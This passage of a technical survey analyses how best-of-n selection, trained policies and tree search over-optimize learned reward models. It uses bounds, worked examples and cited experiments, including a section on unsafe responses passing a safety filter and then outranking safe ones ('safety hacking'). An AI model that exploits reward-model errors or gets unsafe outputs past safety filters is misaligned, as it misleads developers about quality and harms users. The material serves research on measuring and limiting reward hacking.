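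In the first of their two experiments, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries scored them. They set the true reward equal to this score, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose. As the number of draws grew, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then collapsed. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a tuned rule that sometimes returns a lower-scoring response achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. Because they built in the reversal, this experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real reward models have such a reversal.

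The second experiment is closer to practice. It used an existing set of 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. The team trained proxies of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, and in half the setups corrupted 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each proxy scored the responses to 800 of the prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as the number of draws increased, and in those runs a well-chosen number of draws reached the peak. The results show that this curve occurs with trained reward models, but the location of its peak won't carry over to the larger and much stronger proxies that developers now use.

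### How fast the possible damage grows

A developer rarely knows r(u). Huang and colleagues ask what can be guaranteed from one number, the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's outputs. They compare best-of-N with some better policy whose coverage coefficient is C. With a true reward between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most about

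C/N + ε·√N

The first term falls because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second rises because best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most N·ε² and the root mean squared error is at most ε·√N.

With C = 10 and an error of ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.03 at 10 draws, 0.19 at 160, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.00 at 10,000. The reward only runs from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at 10 or 10,000 draws. Cutting the error by a factor of ten, to 0.001, raises the best number of draws less than fivefold, from about 160 to about 740, and the bound there falls to 0.04.

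Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound, which shows that the harm can actually occur. For any error up to 0.25 and any sufficiently large N, there is a task and a reward model on which best-of-N falls short by about ε·√N, apart from logarithmic factors, even though a much better policy lies close to the reference. In their construction, the reward model errs on outputs that are rare under the reference policy, so the errors do harm only once N is large enough for best-of-N to draw those outputs. They also show that, for every N, there is a case where best-of-N falls short by an amount of order ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.01 that is about 0.05, while a more cautious selection rule can guarantee something nearer 0.01. Both lower bounds describe the worst case, and best-of-N may do much better with a particular reward model.

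The experiments confirm this. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per problem from several small language models and selected among them with four reward models of different sizes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy with the smallest reward model first rose and then fell as the number of answers increased. The table shows how much accuracy changed when Phi-3-Mini, one of the language models, drew 8,192 answers instead of one. MATH is a set of harder competition problems.

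| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

The same number of draws lowered accuracy with one reward model and raised it with the other three. Selecting with the OASST model lowered accuracy on the easier problems and had roughly no effect on the harder ones, where its gain of 3.3% was within the margin of error. So the number of draws at which selection starts to do harm depends on the combination of reward model, policy and task. Even where 8,192 draws raised accuracy, a smaller number might have raised it more, so the peak may come before 8,192.

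### Why rare large errors matter more than the average

Two reward models with the same root-mean-square error can give very different results under selection. If one model's scores are all off by exactly 0.1, up or down, the output the system returns is never more than 0.2 worse than the best one it drew, however many it draws. Another model scores 99 outputs in 100 correctly but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, the top score of 1. Its root-mean-square error is also 0.1, yet best-of-100 returns a worthless output 63% of the time. The error is averaged over ordinary outputs, so it gives little weight to the rare, overscored outputs that selection favors.

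Whether more selection makes the true outcome worse depends on how quickly large errors become rare, that is, on the tail of the error distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe tails with a single number θ, where the probability of a score above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). Tails are like those of the bell curve when θ is 2, exponential when θ is 1, and heavy when θ is below 1. The paper proves that the largest of n scores grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ), and that independent draws can reach this rate.

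Squaring the number of draws doubles ln n. Going from 256 draws to 65,536 therefore multiplies the largest value by 1.4 when θ is 2, by 2 when θ is 1 and by 4 when θ is 0.5. If true quality has tails like the bell curve and the reward model's errors have θ = 0.5, drawing more outputs increases the share of the winning score that comes from error.

Kwa and colleagues model selection as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff, and they assume that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has sufficiently lighter tails, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average true reward back down to that of the reference policy. This happens because a large error together with high quality is much rarer than a large error alone, so an extremely high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme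 error on an otherwise ordinary output.

A KL penalty also does little to stop a policy from exploiting such errors, and it does less as the scores get more extreme. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t² under the reference policy, for every t of at least 1. Making scores above 1,000 appear once in 100 outputs instead of once in a million raises the average proxy reward by about 20. This takes a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Making scores above a million appear once in 100,000 outputs instead of once in a trillion gives the same gain with 0.00015 nats. If errors cause these scores, the true reward barely changes in either case.

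Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also used a method for finding adversarial inputs to search for token sequences that one of these models overrated. The best sequence had a natural log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model, so best-of-n would need around e¹³⁴⁰ draws to find it. But neither the sampling nor the search could rule out heavy tails further out.

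### When more samples keep helping

Error in the proxy does not by itself make selection harmful. Gao and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. On average, an output's true reward is then a fixed share of its proxy reward, equal to the true reward's share of the total variance. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real on average. With both standard deviations at 1, best-of-10 raises true reward by an average of 1.09, best-of-100 by 1.77 and best-of-1,000 by 2.29. The proxy reward rises by twice as much each time, so it overstates the improvement, but more draws never make the average outcome worse.

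Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a wider class of errors. Stricter selection raises true reward without bound if the error is independent of true reward, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and true reward has no upper limit. They also found light tails in open reward models, so it is puzzling that Gao and colleagues still found a decline in true reward.

Kwa and colleagues think the condition that fails is independence. They describe a case in which true reward follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tails are light. Yet the average true reward is 0.74 among the top 37% of outputs by proxy reward and only 0.34 among the top 5%. Excellent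 outputs are rare, so at the top they are outnumbered by middling ones whose scores were raised by noise.

Gao and colleagues offer a related explanation for their own data. Optimization moves outputs away from those the reward model was trained on, to where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues mention two other possibilities: a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models may have had them. Nobody has settled the matter, but under all of these explanations a reward model can have low average error on ordinary outputs, so a developer has to check true reward among the outputs that selection returns.

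A sound verifier, meaning one that never passes a wrong output, removes the problem. The reward model's error is zero, so the rising term in Huang and colleagues' bound vanishes, leaving only C/N. If 1% of outputs are correct, the system finds a correct one within 100 draws 63% of the time and within 459 draws 99% of the time.

Drawing more outputs can lower true success when a reward model selects among them, but not when a pass-or-fail verifier does, even if the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose that 1% of outputs are correct and pass, while 0.1% are wrong and pass. Any passing output that the system returns has a 91% chance of being correct, however many outputs it draws, because the verifier doesn't rank one passing output above another. As the system draws more outputs, true success rises until it levels off at 91%.

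More selection can make the outcome worse on problems that the model almost never solves. If one output in 100,000 is correct and one in 1,000 is wrong but passes the check, then 99% of the passing outputs are wrong. At 1,000 draws, the system returns a passing output 64% of the time. In uses where a wrong answer that appears verified is worse than an admission of failure, every additional draw on such a problem does harm. Average accuracy over a benchmark doesn't show this harm, because it counts a wrong answer the same as no answer.

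### Where the threshold falls after training

Developers often tune the number of draws on one policy and then train that policy further. Best-of-n on a policy that has distilled best-of-m on the same proxy is the same as best-of-(nm) on the reference policy, so training lowers the best number of draws by a factor of m. If true reward peaks at best-of-64 on the reference policy, and the trained policy has distilled best-of-16, true reward at deployment peaks at 64/16 = 4 draws.

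Suppose the top 1 in 4,160 outputs is worthless and the proxy ranks everything below it perfectly. The threshold on the reference policy is then 64 draws. The table gives the average true reward for both policies.

| Draws at deployment | Reference policy | Policy distilled from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

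A developer who found best-of-64 to be optimal before training and kept using it afterwards would get a true outcome of 0.78, compared with 0.94 from sampling the trained policy once. The share of worthless outputs rises from 1.5% to 22%, and this increase can't be detected from the proxy reward or the training divergence. If training optimizes as much as best-of-64 or more, the true outcome is already at or past its peak, and even choosing the better of two samples makes it worse.

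A similar rule applies to KL-penalized training, although it does not produce exactly the best-of-m distribution. The policy from the previous section, whose density over the proxy quantile u is proportional to exp(5u), is 5.03 times as likely as the reference policy to produce the top outputs. Near the top of the ranking, n draws from it act like about 5n draws from the reference, so the threshold falls from 64 draws to about 13, even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.65 nats.

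The training divergence can be smaller still. In the earlier example, where training makes the one-in-1,000 flaw ten times as common with a divergence of 0.014 nats, the threshold falls from 31 draws to 9 or 10, and the best true reward that selection can reach falls from 0.94 to 0.82. In this example, the policy produces fewer safe draws and doesn't get better at anything.

The exact factor of 16 depends on several assumptions. Distillation must be perfect, the two stages must use the same proxy, and ties between scores must be rare. Training must also leave r(u) unchanged, so that outputs at a given proxy quantile are as good after training as before. Gao and colleagues found evidence against this last assumption. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n but later reached a higher peak, so outputs with the same proxy score were not equally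 good. Reinforcement learning might therefore leave more or less room for selection than the simple division suggests, depending on how far training has gone.

They also ran the two methods separately, so we can't use their curves to test the prediction directly. In WebGPT, reinforcement learning added little to best-of-64. A shifted threshold would produce this result, but the loss of variety could also explain it.

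The number of draws beyond which the true outcome gets worse also varies by prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that the safe number may be impossible to know in practice, especially for individual prompts. The number that maximizes the average outcome can be far too high for some prompts and far too low for others, and training shifts each prompt's best number by a different amount.

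## Does a pessimism margin or a safety filter still hold under search?

A developer can try to make the score safer to maximize instead of searching for a safe number of draws. One way is to subtract a pessimism margin from each score. Another is to have a separate safety model discard dangerous outputs before the system ranks the rest. Either measure can work well when the system draws one output but fail when it draws hundreds.

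### How many draws exhaust a margin

Suppose the reward model's error on each output is an independent draw from a bell curve, and the developer sets a margin of k standard deviations. One error stays within the margin with probability Φ(k), the share of a bell curve that lies below k standard deviations. All n errors stay within it with probability Φ(k)ⁿ, so

P(at least one error exceeds the margin) = 1 − Φ(k)ⁿ

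| Margin (standard deviations) | Chance that one output exceeds it | Draws for an even chance | Draws for an even chance after distilling best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 513 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.003% | about 22,000 | about 1,400 |

The last column assumes that all outputs are equally good, so the proxy ranks them by their errors alone. Each draw from a policy that has distilled best-of-16 on this proxy then counts as the highest-scoring of 16 draws from the reference policy. The proxy's error on a single output of the distilled policy exceeds a margin of two standard deviations 31% of the time.

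If outputs differ in quality, the output with the highest score may not be the one with the largest error. Suppose true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. In 1,000 draws, at least one error exceeds three standard deviations 74% of the time, but the highest-scoring output's error does so only about 17% of the time.

The margin therefore has to grow with the number of draws. To keep the chance in the formula at 5%, it must be 1.64 standard deviations for one draw, 2.73 for 16, 3.54 for 256 and 4.21 for 4,096. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general bound for errors whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. On average, the selected answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, apart from any offset that all answers to a prompt share.

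This limit grows slowly with n only because the tails are light. If the errors have exponential tails and the same standard deviation, a margin of four standard deviations has an even chance of failing after about 400 draws instead of 22,000.

### Why the margin must differ between outputs

Subtracting the same three-standard-deviation margin from every score doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n returns the same output. The margin matters only if the system compares the output's score with one that has no margin subtracted, such as the score of a safe default answer.

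Suppose the default's value is known and the system replaces it only when a candidate's score exceeds that value by at least three standard deviations of the scoring error. If every candidate is exactly as good as the default, 513 draws give an even chance of a replacement, which does no harm. If every candidate is one standard deviation worse, a replacement is harmful and requires an error of at least four standard deviations, so an even chance of one takes about 22,000 draws.

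A margin that varies with uncertainty changes the ranking of outputs. In an invented case, all outputs are equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on 99% of them and 1 on the other 1%. The designer wants to avoid the uncertain 1%, because their scores mean little. Without a margin, best-of-1,000 returns one of them about 98% of the time. Subtracting three standard deviations of each output's error from its score lowers this to about 1%, but it rises to about 10% at 10,000 draws and 57% at 100,000. The margin delays the problem by several orders of magnitude in the number of draws, provided that the developer's estimate of the uncertainty is right.

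### Ensembles of reward models

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did this in the synthetic setting that Gao and colleagues had introduced, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained five small proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

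- the mean, which one badly wrong model can still inflate
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five

Under best-of-n, true reward did not decline with either conservative rule up to 12,500 draws, but it did decline with the ensemble mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised final true reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy.

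Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, was harder to control. The conservative rules reduced the decline in true reward but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty whose coefficient was 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which gave up a lot of true reward.

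The experiments don't isolate why PPO needed the KL penalty, but one explanation fits well. Unlike best-of-n, PPO has no cap on how much it can raise an output's probability, so it can concentrate on answers that all five models overrate, which disagreement can't flag. In the runs with noisy labels and no KL penalty, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean, but only about 20% when it maximized the variance-penalized score. With the variance penalty, the policy mostly avoided answers that the models disagreed about, but some overoptimization remained. The KL penalty limits movement toward any unusual answer, whether or not the models agree on it.

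Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO separately. Their results therefore don't show how many samples best-of-n can draw before a conservative score stops being reliable, if PPO has already trained the policy against that score. Their models were also small by current standards.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Afrin and Shihab work out how much an ensemble can gain. If J reward models have errors of equal size σ, and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is

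σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging four reward models halves the standard deviation of the error if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it if they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). In an audit with four models, the measured reduction was what about 1.5 independent models would give. A margin of three standard deviations of a single model's error would reach an even chance of failure after 513 draws with one model, about 5,800 with 1.5 independent models, and about 700 million with four.

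The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic because Afrin and Shihab measured each model's error against another learned judge, and they show that noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error that all the models share.

They also prove that the scores alone can never reveal a shared error. If all the models overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Detecting the difference requires an outside check, such as a verifier or a human. Even with such a check, the limit they certified on the error using 80 pairs of answers to math problems was too wide to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

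According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that an ensemble can still be exploited where its members share an error, and that members differ more usefully if they diverge before reward-model training. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initialization of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data, so they probably shared many errors.

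In another test, Afrin and Shihab combined up to five judges to select among 32 answers to each math problem. Five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did on average. Neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement clearly beat averaging the scores. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a single attempt, so the test had little statistical power to tell these three methods apart.

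### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Instead of disagreement, Yu and colleagues penalize atypical answers, which they detect by a small network's error in predicting the reward model's features. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model and selected among them with OASST, the weak reward model that lowered accuracy on grade-school math in Huang and colleagues' tests. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512.

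| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline in every test, although the team had trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. In one case, a long wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 fell to 996th with the penalty.

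On the two harder tests, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts the reward model learned, which dominate its scores on problems much harder than those it trained on. They conclude that the penalty needs more weight where the reward model is less reliable. A weight that works on easy problems can therefore be too small on hard ones, and a deployed system usually can't determine in advance whether a problem is easy or hard.

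Penalties based on the uncertainty networks that reproduced the features most accurately gave lower peak accuracy, because those networks also reproduced the features of unusual answers well and no longer flagged them.

### A margin that exists only in training

Much recent work applies pessimism during training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores and uses it to derive an adjusted reward for the usual KL-penalized objective. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats each policy in an ensemble as an estimate of the reward and uses the lowest estimate.

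If the deployed system then selects with the raw score, it drops the margin. In the three-answer example, subtracting the uncertainties ranked the correct answer B above the wrong answer C. If answer A's uncertainty is zero, KL-penalized training with β = 1 on the pessimistic scores leaves C at 6% of outputs, compared with 21% when training uses the raw scores. Best-of-16 on the policy trained on pessimistic scores returns C 64% of the time if it ranks by the raw score and about 0.02% of the time if it ranks by the pessimistic score.

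### What a safety filter lets through

A filter rejects some outputs outright, and the system maximizes reward over the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes the simplest version, in which the system draws n outputs, discards those that a learned safety model scores below a cutoff, and returns the remaining output with the highest proxy reward. If nothing passes, the system declines to answer.

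The paper separates two sources of harm. Contamination is the unsafe share of the outputs that pass the filter. Amplification is the further rise in that share when the system picks the highest-scoring output. "Safety hacking" is the paper's term for returning an unsafe output that passes the filter.

To bound how often this happens, choose any score t. Let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The system must return an unsafe output if no safe draw lands above t and at least one unsafe draw does. It cannot return one if at least one safe draw lands above t and no unsafe draw does. These two events give the bounds

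(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ ≤ P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ + (1 − a − b)ⁿ

The two sides can use different values of t. If 1% of draws are unsafe but still pass the filter and outscore every safe draw, then a = 0 and b = 0.01, and the lower bound reduces to the rare-flaw formula, 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. Training that raises b to 0.1, which takes only about 0.14 nats, raises the bound at 16 draws from 15% to 81%.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the unsafe rate approaches 100% as a system draws more outputs if, among the outputs that pass the filter, the scores of unsafe ones have a heavier upper tail than those of safe ones. This can happen however accurate the filter and the reward model are on average. In their proof's example, a share ε of outputs is unsafe, barely passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe ones. The average errors of the filter and the reward model shrink toward zero with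 ε, but a system that draws 3/ε outputs still returns an unsafe one 95% of the time.

In their simulated example, 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Outputs that pass have a true reward of 0.8 if safe and 0.2 if unsafe. The reward model's scores add Gaussian noise to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

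The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, while the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. (The lower bound with t = 1.75 gives 99% unsafe.) When the team set the reward model's noise to 0.2 on both safe and unsafe outputs, the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 draws. When the system chose at random among the outputs that passed the filter, the unsafe rate stayed near its starting value. So more draws did harm only because the reward model's errors were larger on unsafe outputs.

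### The test with language models

Wachi and colleagues then took 714 prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark decided which responses were unsafe. The rates below include only cases in which at least one response passed the filter.

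| Reward model | Unsafe with 1 draw | Unsafe with 256 draws | Only unsafe responses passed | An unsafe response outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns split the rate at 256 draws by cause, with small rounding differences. The 1.6% is the same for both reward models because it depends only on the filter and the sampled responses. At one draw, every unsafe answer occurs because only an unsafe response passed the filter. More draws almost always add a safe response that passes, so the risk shifts to the reward model ranking an unsafe response above it.

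The two runs used the same responses, filter and safety labels, so the unsafe rate rose in one and fell in the other only because the rankings differed. Among responses that passed the filter, Beaver's ranking had a larger share of unsafe ones at the top, while Skywork's had a larger share of safe ones there and so worked as a second safety check. A developer can't predict from the filter's error rate whether the unsafe rate will rise or fall, but can measure how the safe and unsafe responses that pass compare at the top of the ranking.

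The rise with Beaver is far smaller than in the simulation, and it shows amplification only on these prompts and at up to 256 draws. With ShieldGemma, a different safety filter, the unsafe rate under Beaver rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so this evidence is weaker. The fall with Skywork may not hold with more draws. Classifiers assigned all the safety labels and may have labeled some harmless responses unsafe.

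### A limit on how far selection can concentrate

Wachi and colleagues also ask what happens if the system can't concentrate too much on any group of responses. They start from the policy's outputs that pass the filter. Let κ be the unsafe share of these, and let C be the coverage coefficient of the final selection relative to them. They prove that

|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

The bound doesn't include the number of draws, so if the coverage coefficient C stays below a fixed value, drawing more outputs can't push the unsafe rate past a fixed limit. Plain best-of-n lacks this protection because its C grows roughly in proportion to n.

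Their method for holding C down, constrained pessimistic sampling, applies to the filtered outputs the same kind of chi-squared regularization that Huang and colleagues proposed for best-of-n. It first clips the proxy rewards to a fixed range, then gives each output that passed a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

r is the clipped score, β sets the strength of the limit, and the system chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then picks each output with probability proportional to its weight. C is then at most 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the clipping range.

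In the simulated example, κ is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, so C is at most 5 and the unsafe rate can't exceed about 34%. The measured rate was much lower, between 1.5% and 2.4% at every number of draws up to 8,192. With β at 0.02, the method came closer to always picking the highest-scoring draw, and the unsafe rate at 8,192 draws was 15%.

The bound is weak for rare flaws. If one passing output in 10,000 is unsafe and C is 5, the bound on the unsafe rate is about 2%, or 200 times the starting rate.

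Limiting C also can't remove the unsafe outputs that the filter has let through. At C = 1 the system picks at random from the outputs that passed, so the unsafe rate is exactly κ. Keeping C close to 1 keeps the rate near κ, which helps if the reward model favors unsafe outputs but hurts if it favors safe ones. With Skywork at 256 draws, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n.

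For a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, κ is the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter after that training. If training raised this share from 1% to 10%, the limit keeps the deployed system's unsafe share near 10%. The coefficient C also leaves out the filter's own effect. If a share q of outputs passes, the coverage coefficient relative to the unfiltered policy is C/q, which is 2.5 times C in the simulated example.

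The analysis covers only independent draws that the system filters once and then ranks. It excludes tree search and self-refinement, where earlier scores influence what the system generates next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods amplify a filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

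## Does tree search add pressure faster than independent sampling?

Tree search compares unfinished answers, while best-of-n compares only complete ones. The simplest form of tree search generates several candidates for each step and keeps only the one with the highest score. Each step builds on candidates already selected for their scores, so the effects of selection multiply across steps.

### How selection accumulates over steps

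An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its steps. This is the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(search ‖ policy) = Σ over steps t of E[ KL of step t, given the steps before it ]

E averages over the partial answers that the search reaches. If the system picks the best of m candidates at each of T steps, every step contributes the best-of-m divergence, and the total is

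T · [ln m − (m − 1)/m]

With 4 candidates at each of 20 steps, the total is 20 × 0.636 = 12.7 nats. The system writes and scores 80 steps, as much text as four complete answers. The table gives the totals for 20 steps.

| Candidates per step | Steps scored | KL of stepwise search (nats) | KL of best-of-n with the same amount of text (nats) | Complete answers needed to match stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
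| 2 | 40 | 3.9 | 0.19 | about 130 |
| 4 | 80 | 12.7 | 0.64 | about 900,000 |
| 8 | 160 | 24.1 | 1.20 | about 79 billion |

These figures assume that the system draws the candidates at each step independently, that candidates rarely repeat or tie, and that it carries only one partial answer forward. In practice, candidates often repeat. When a step is nearly forced, such as simplifying an equation, all four candidates are the same and selection adds nothing. If only 5 of the 20 steps offer a real choice, the total divergence drops to 3.2 nats, the same as for best-of-64.

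Equal KL also doesn't mean equal quality. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of 20 independent step scores, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking the best of 4 at every step earns an average total of 20.6. Picking the best of 4 complete answers earns 4.6, and the best of 900,000 earns 21.7, so stepwise search gets nearly the same score as the largest sample while generating a tiny fraction of the text. But if the step scores are unrelated to quality, the search still adds 12.7 nats of KL and the true reward does not change. Steps are also harder to score than complete answers, because a promising partial answer can still end badly.

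The two methods also differ in their worst case. Best-of-4 has a coverage coefficient of 2.29 at each step, and over 20 steps these coefficients multiply to about 15 million. Best-of-900,000 has the same KL divergence but a coverage coefficient of only about 460,000. The upper bound on the reward model's average error grows with the square root of this coefficient, so it is nearly six times higher for stepwise search.

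Whether stepwise search makes a flaw more common than independent sampling does depends on how many steps the flaw needs. Suppose a single step is flawed with probability 0.001 and a flawed candidate always wins the comparison. Best-of-4 at each of 20 steps returns a flawed answer 7.7% of the time, and so does best-of-4 over complete answers, because both sample 80 steps.

Suppose that a convincing but wrong argument needs five particular steps, that the policy proposes each of them one time in ten, and that the scorer always ranks them highest. One sample in 100,000 contains the whole argument. Best-of-16 over complete answers returns it 0.016% of the time, while best-of-16 at each step returns it 36% of the time. Stepwise search helps by the same amount when the five steps form a correct proof and the scorer ranks them highest. Best-of-n over complete answers can make a given answer at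 most n times as likely, but best-of-4 at each of 20 steps can make it up to about a trillion times as likely.

Training on the same score adds to the divergence at every step. If the policy has distilled best-of-4 for each step and the deployed system applies best-of-4 again, every step is equivalent to best-of-16 and the total is 36.7 nats. Adding the two stages' separate divergences would give only 25.5. The difference is 0.56 nats when the system selects once among complete answers, but here it arises at each of the 20 steps.

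### Monte-Carlo tree search as a weakening penalty

Monte-Carlo tree search, best known from the game-playing system AlphaZero, doesn't commit to a step as soon as it has scored it. It runs many simulations from the current position. At each point, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated value of the move, π(a) is the probability that the policy gives it (called the prior), n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total number of simulations and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried. When the simulations end, the system chooses each move with a probability proportional to n(a).

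The designers of AlphaZero arrived at this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that it approximately solves a problem much like KL-penalized training. The share of visits that each move receives tracks the distribution y that maximizes

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ y), where λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

Here q(a) is the search's estimate of a move's value and |A| is the number of available moves. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual training penalty, so y gives some probability to every move that the prior does. The solution is y(a) = λ · π(a)/(α − q(a)), with α set so that the probabilities sum to one.

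The coefficient λ has the same role in search that β has in training. Grill and colleagues describe λ as decreasing in N, the number of simulations, but this is true only once N exceeds the number of moves. Below that point, λ increases with N. When N is much larger than the number of moves, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations reduce it to about a tenth.

The three-answer example shows how quickly the penalty weakens. The proxy rewards of A, B and C are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, c is 1, and these values stay fixed during the search. The last two columns give the share of the wrong answer, C, in the exact solution when the search starts from the reference policy (where C has a probability of 5%) and from the KL-trained policy (21%).

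| Simulations | λ | C, starting from 5% | C, starting from 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 71% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.097 | 88% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 96% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 99% | 99% |

By 100 simulations the starting probability hardly matters, so a stricter training penalty would barely have changed what the search returns. The prior has more influence over which moves the search tries at all. Grill and colleagues point out that the search needs many simulations before it samples some moves even once. A low prior on a flawed move can therefore protect the system when the search runs few simulations, but that protection can disappear as the number grows.

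Visit shares also lag behind the exact solution. If that solution stays constant during the search, the gap for any move is at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), or about two percentage points in the example at 100 simulations. Grill and colleagues treat the lag as a defect, because a newly discovered high-value line of play needs many more visits before it affects the choice of move. Their version of AlphaZero, which uses the exact solution, did better on Atari games and continuous control tasks, especially with few simulations. But when the high value is an error, the lag delays the damage, so their version would probably also act on overrated moves sooner.

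In a deployed system, the trained policy supplies the search's prior, so the penalty inside the search measures distance from that policy. AlphaZero also trains the policy to imitate the search, then searches again from the new policy. Each round therefore starts from a different policy, as in repeated distillation of best-of-n. This is safe in chess because the rules determine who won, but the same loop around a learned reward model would have no such check.

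### When the planner and the policy diverge

Robot control experiments have directly measured what happens when search diverges from training. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model that predicts the effects of its actions. TD-MPC2, a leading method of this kind, also learns a policy and a value function, which estimates future reward. Its planner samples short sequences of actions, simulates them in the learned model, adds the estimated value of each final state, and shifts its sampling toward the best sequences. The robot takes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again.

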